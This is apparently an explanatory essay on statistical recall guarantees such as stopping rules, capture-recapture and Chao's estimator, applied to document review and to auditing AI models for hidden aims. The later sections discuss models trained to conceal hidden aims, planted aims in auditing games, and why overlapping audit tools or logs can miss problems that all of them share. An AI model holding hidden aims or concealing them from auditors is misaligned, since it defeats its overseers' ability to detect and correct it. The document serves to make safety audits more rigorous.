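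For a secret sample of r relevant documents and a recall target t, the team stops at the smallest number j for which

Σ (from k = 0 to j − 1) C(r, k) × t^k × (1 − t)^(r − k) ≥ 0.95

C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from r. The sum is the probability that the search finds fewer than j of the sample before it reaches the target recall, so there is at most a 5 percent chance that it finds its jth secret document too early. With 14 secret documents and a target of 80 percent, the chance of finding all 14 before reaching the target is 0.8^14, or 4.4 percent. A search that finds all 14 therefore has a recall of at least 80 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Thirteen would not be enough, since 0.8^13 is 5.5 percent.

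| Relevant documents in the secret sample | Number the search must find | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 22 | 21 | 95% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

The team can check its progress as often as it likes, because checking doesn't change which document it stops at. The calculation already accounts for the randomness of that stopping point.

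A small sample is easier to collect but can make the search much longer, because one hard-to-find document may delay the end of the search. In one of the researchers' tests on news articles, the longest of 100 trials took 14 times as much work with a sample of 14 as with a sample of 30. A small sample also makes mistakes more serious. If the expert wrongly includes one irrelevant document among the 14, the search may never reach it.

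*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) develops further guarantees of this kind. They require a team to fix its search method and rules before seeing the labels, and assume that the labels contain no errors. Dimm's staged test also sets its rules in advance. It starts with a random sample of 25 relevant documents. A search passes if it found at least 24 of them and fails if it found 14 or fewer. A result in between leads to a larger sample, up to 400, with limits that keep the total risk of a wrong decision small.

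### A report that no hidden aim was found

All of these methods need a random sample of real positives. An auditor looking for a hidden aim has no such sample, because nobody can list a model's aims and draw 14 at random. If the model has no hidden aims and the audit finds none, recall is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

Auditors can still run an elusion test on transcripts. If they read 2,995 random transcripts and find no sign of a hidden aim, they can say that fewer than 0.1 percent of such transcripts contain a sign they would recognise. In a million conversations, up to 1,000 could still contain one. If auditors would recognise only half of the signs, the limit for transcripts with any sign doubles to 0.2 percent. An aim that affects the model's behaviour only in rare circumstances might not appear in ordinary transcripts at all.

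How much a clean report should reassure us depends on the audit's recall, the share of hidden aims it finds. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden aim and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 80 percent of hidden aims, a clean report lowers the chance that the model has one from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If it finds 13 percent, as the agent with an NLA did in one auditing game, the chance falls only to about 9 percent.

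### Planted aims and natural ones

In place of a sample of real hidden aims, researchers usually plant some, as in auditing games. If auditors examine 14 models, each with a different planted aim, and find all 14, the calculation used for the secret documents gives a recall of at least 80 percent. If they miss one, the lower limit drops to about 70 percent. Both figures apply only to the set of aims that researchers think of planting and know how to plant.

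A lawyer who tested STAIRS by planting a few memos about the accident would probably have used the word "accident" in them. The search would have found all the planted ones, and the lawyer would have become even more confident in it. Similarly, researchers tend to plant aims they can describe, and auditors search for things that people can describe. The traces left by narrow training may make planted aims even easier to find.

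Recall can be much lower on messy cases than on simple test cases. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested how well language models find security flaws in code. In C files, Qwen2.5-72B found 91 percent of the flaws when each file contained one, but only 39 percent when each contained nine. Nearly everything it reported was a real flaw in both cases, so measuring precision would not have revealed the drop in recall. A team that tested it only on files with a single planted flaw would have greatly overestimated the share it finds in files with many.

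Planted cases are more useful for rejecting an audit than for certifying one. If auditors often miss planted aims, which are probably easier to find than natural ones, their clean reports deserve little weight. If they find nearly all of them, the value of that result depends on how varied the planted aims were. It would help if the person planting the aims used several training methods and didn't know which tools the auditors would use. It would also help to report recall separately for each method, because an average could hide a method whose aims auditors always miss. Some of the models should have no planted aim, so that auditors can't succeed by always reporting one.

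Developers could also collect the problems that emerged after each release and count how many the earlier audit had found. These problems occurred naturally, but they too are a biased sample, because they include only the ones somebody eventually noticed.

### Estimating the total from overlap

Capture-recapture needs no list of true cases. Ecologists developed it to count animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and later see how many of a second catch are already marked. Auditors can treat the findings of two tools as the two catches. If one tool finds n₁ problems, the other finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

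N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one tool finds 20 problems in a model, another finds 15, and 10 of these are found by both. The second tool therefore finds half of the problems that the first tool finds. If it also finds half of all the problems, the model has about 30 in total. Together the tools find 25 different problems, so both tools missed about five.

The estimate assumes that a problem found by one tool is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Tools with shared blind spots break this assumption. If the model has another 30 problems that neither tool can detect, the two lists don't change, and the estimate is still 30 when the true total is 60. The team would believe it had found 83 percent of the problems when it had found 42 percent. A milder version of this error occurs when some problems are easier for both tools to find, which increases the overlap.

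False findings, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If the five problems that only the second tool reported are all mistakes, the total should be 20 × 10 / 10, or 20, instead of 30. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) compares this to "ghost" animals in ecology, which appear when an error in a genetic test makes one animal look like two. The ghost is never caught again, so it adds to the count but not to the overlap. The estimate is also too high when the tools specialise in different kinds of problem, because their lists overlap less than they would by chance.

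### Overlap as a stopping rule

Software engineers have long used overlap between inspectors to estimate how many faults remain in a program. Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, adapted the idea to decide when to stop reading documents. Five classifiers each propose documents for a person to read, and the system records which classifiers proposed each relevant one. The estimate uses the number found by exactly one classifier, f₁, and the number found by exactly two, f₂:

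N = documents found + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

If many relevant documents were found by only one classifier, there are probably many that none of them found. In one example, a person had read 500 of 2,481 documents and found 92 relevant ones. Of those, 40 were found by only one classifier and 33 by exactly two, so the estimated total was 92 + 40²/(2 × 33), or about 116. The true number was 120. The 95 percent interval ran from 103 to 145. The researchers' cautious rule uses the upper end, which gives a recall of only 63 percent (92/145), so the search would continue.

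Bron and colleagues report that the rule worked well in simulations on several collections. The formula also allows for some documents being harder to find than others, in which case its result is a lower limit. But all five classifiers learn from the same reader's verdicts on the same texts, so they might all classify a document about the "air truck" as irrelevant. The system also recalculates its estimate after each verdict, so stopping at the first good value could introduce the bias that Lewis and colleagues describe.

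Running one tool twice is an even weaker check. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) had language models search software for security flaws twice. An average run found between 68 and 91 percent of what a model found in both runs together. Assuming runs of equal size, the two-list formula would put the total about 30 percent above the combined findings for the least consistent model and about 1 percent above for the most consistent. But the most consistent model may be repeating itself, and a tool that finds the same ten problems every time will appear to have found everything even if it missed many others.

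### Records that fail together

Theodoro (2026), *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested overlap estimates where the true count was known. Theodoro replayed AI agents' recorded sessions on a system with three incomplete records: the agents' reports of their actions, the log of the service that received those actions, and the final state of the files and messages the agents had changed. Theodoro repeatedly shut down the software that forwarded the agents' reports and the service's log, so that both lost entries at the same time.

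With all three records, the 95 percent interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. (Theodoro had planned 300 runs but excluded 23 because of faults. If those count as failures, the result no longer clearly meets the 90 percent standard set in advance.) With only the two logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs. The logs had failed together, so comparing them made each look nearly complete.

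Theodoro also simulated smaller violations of the assumptions. When the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final state could not show, the interval contained the true count only 19 percent of the time, and it was barely wider than before. Theodoro concludes that people have to look in the system's design for shared failures, because they can't detect them from the estimate.

For an audit, this means choosing tools that are likely to fail for different reasons. An NLA and an SAE that read activations from the same layer would both miss an aim that leaves no trace in that layer. A search of the training data or a set of behavioural tests would have different weaknesses, so the overlap between its findings and the NLA's would be more informative.

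If two tools both find no hidden aims, there is no overlap to measure, so the method can't be used. A team could instead apply it to all the odd behaviours that its tools did find, and estimate how many it missed. But if training had taught the model to conceal a hidden aim, that aim would be harder to find than the behaviours on the lists, and the team could infer little about it from the estimate.
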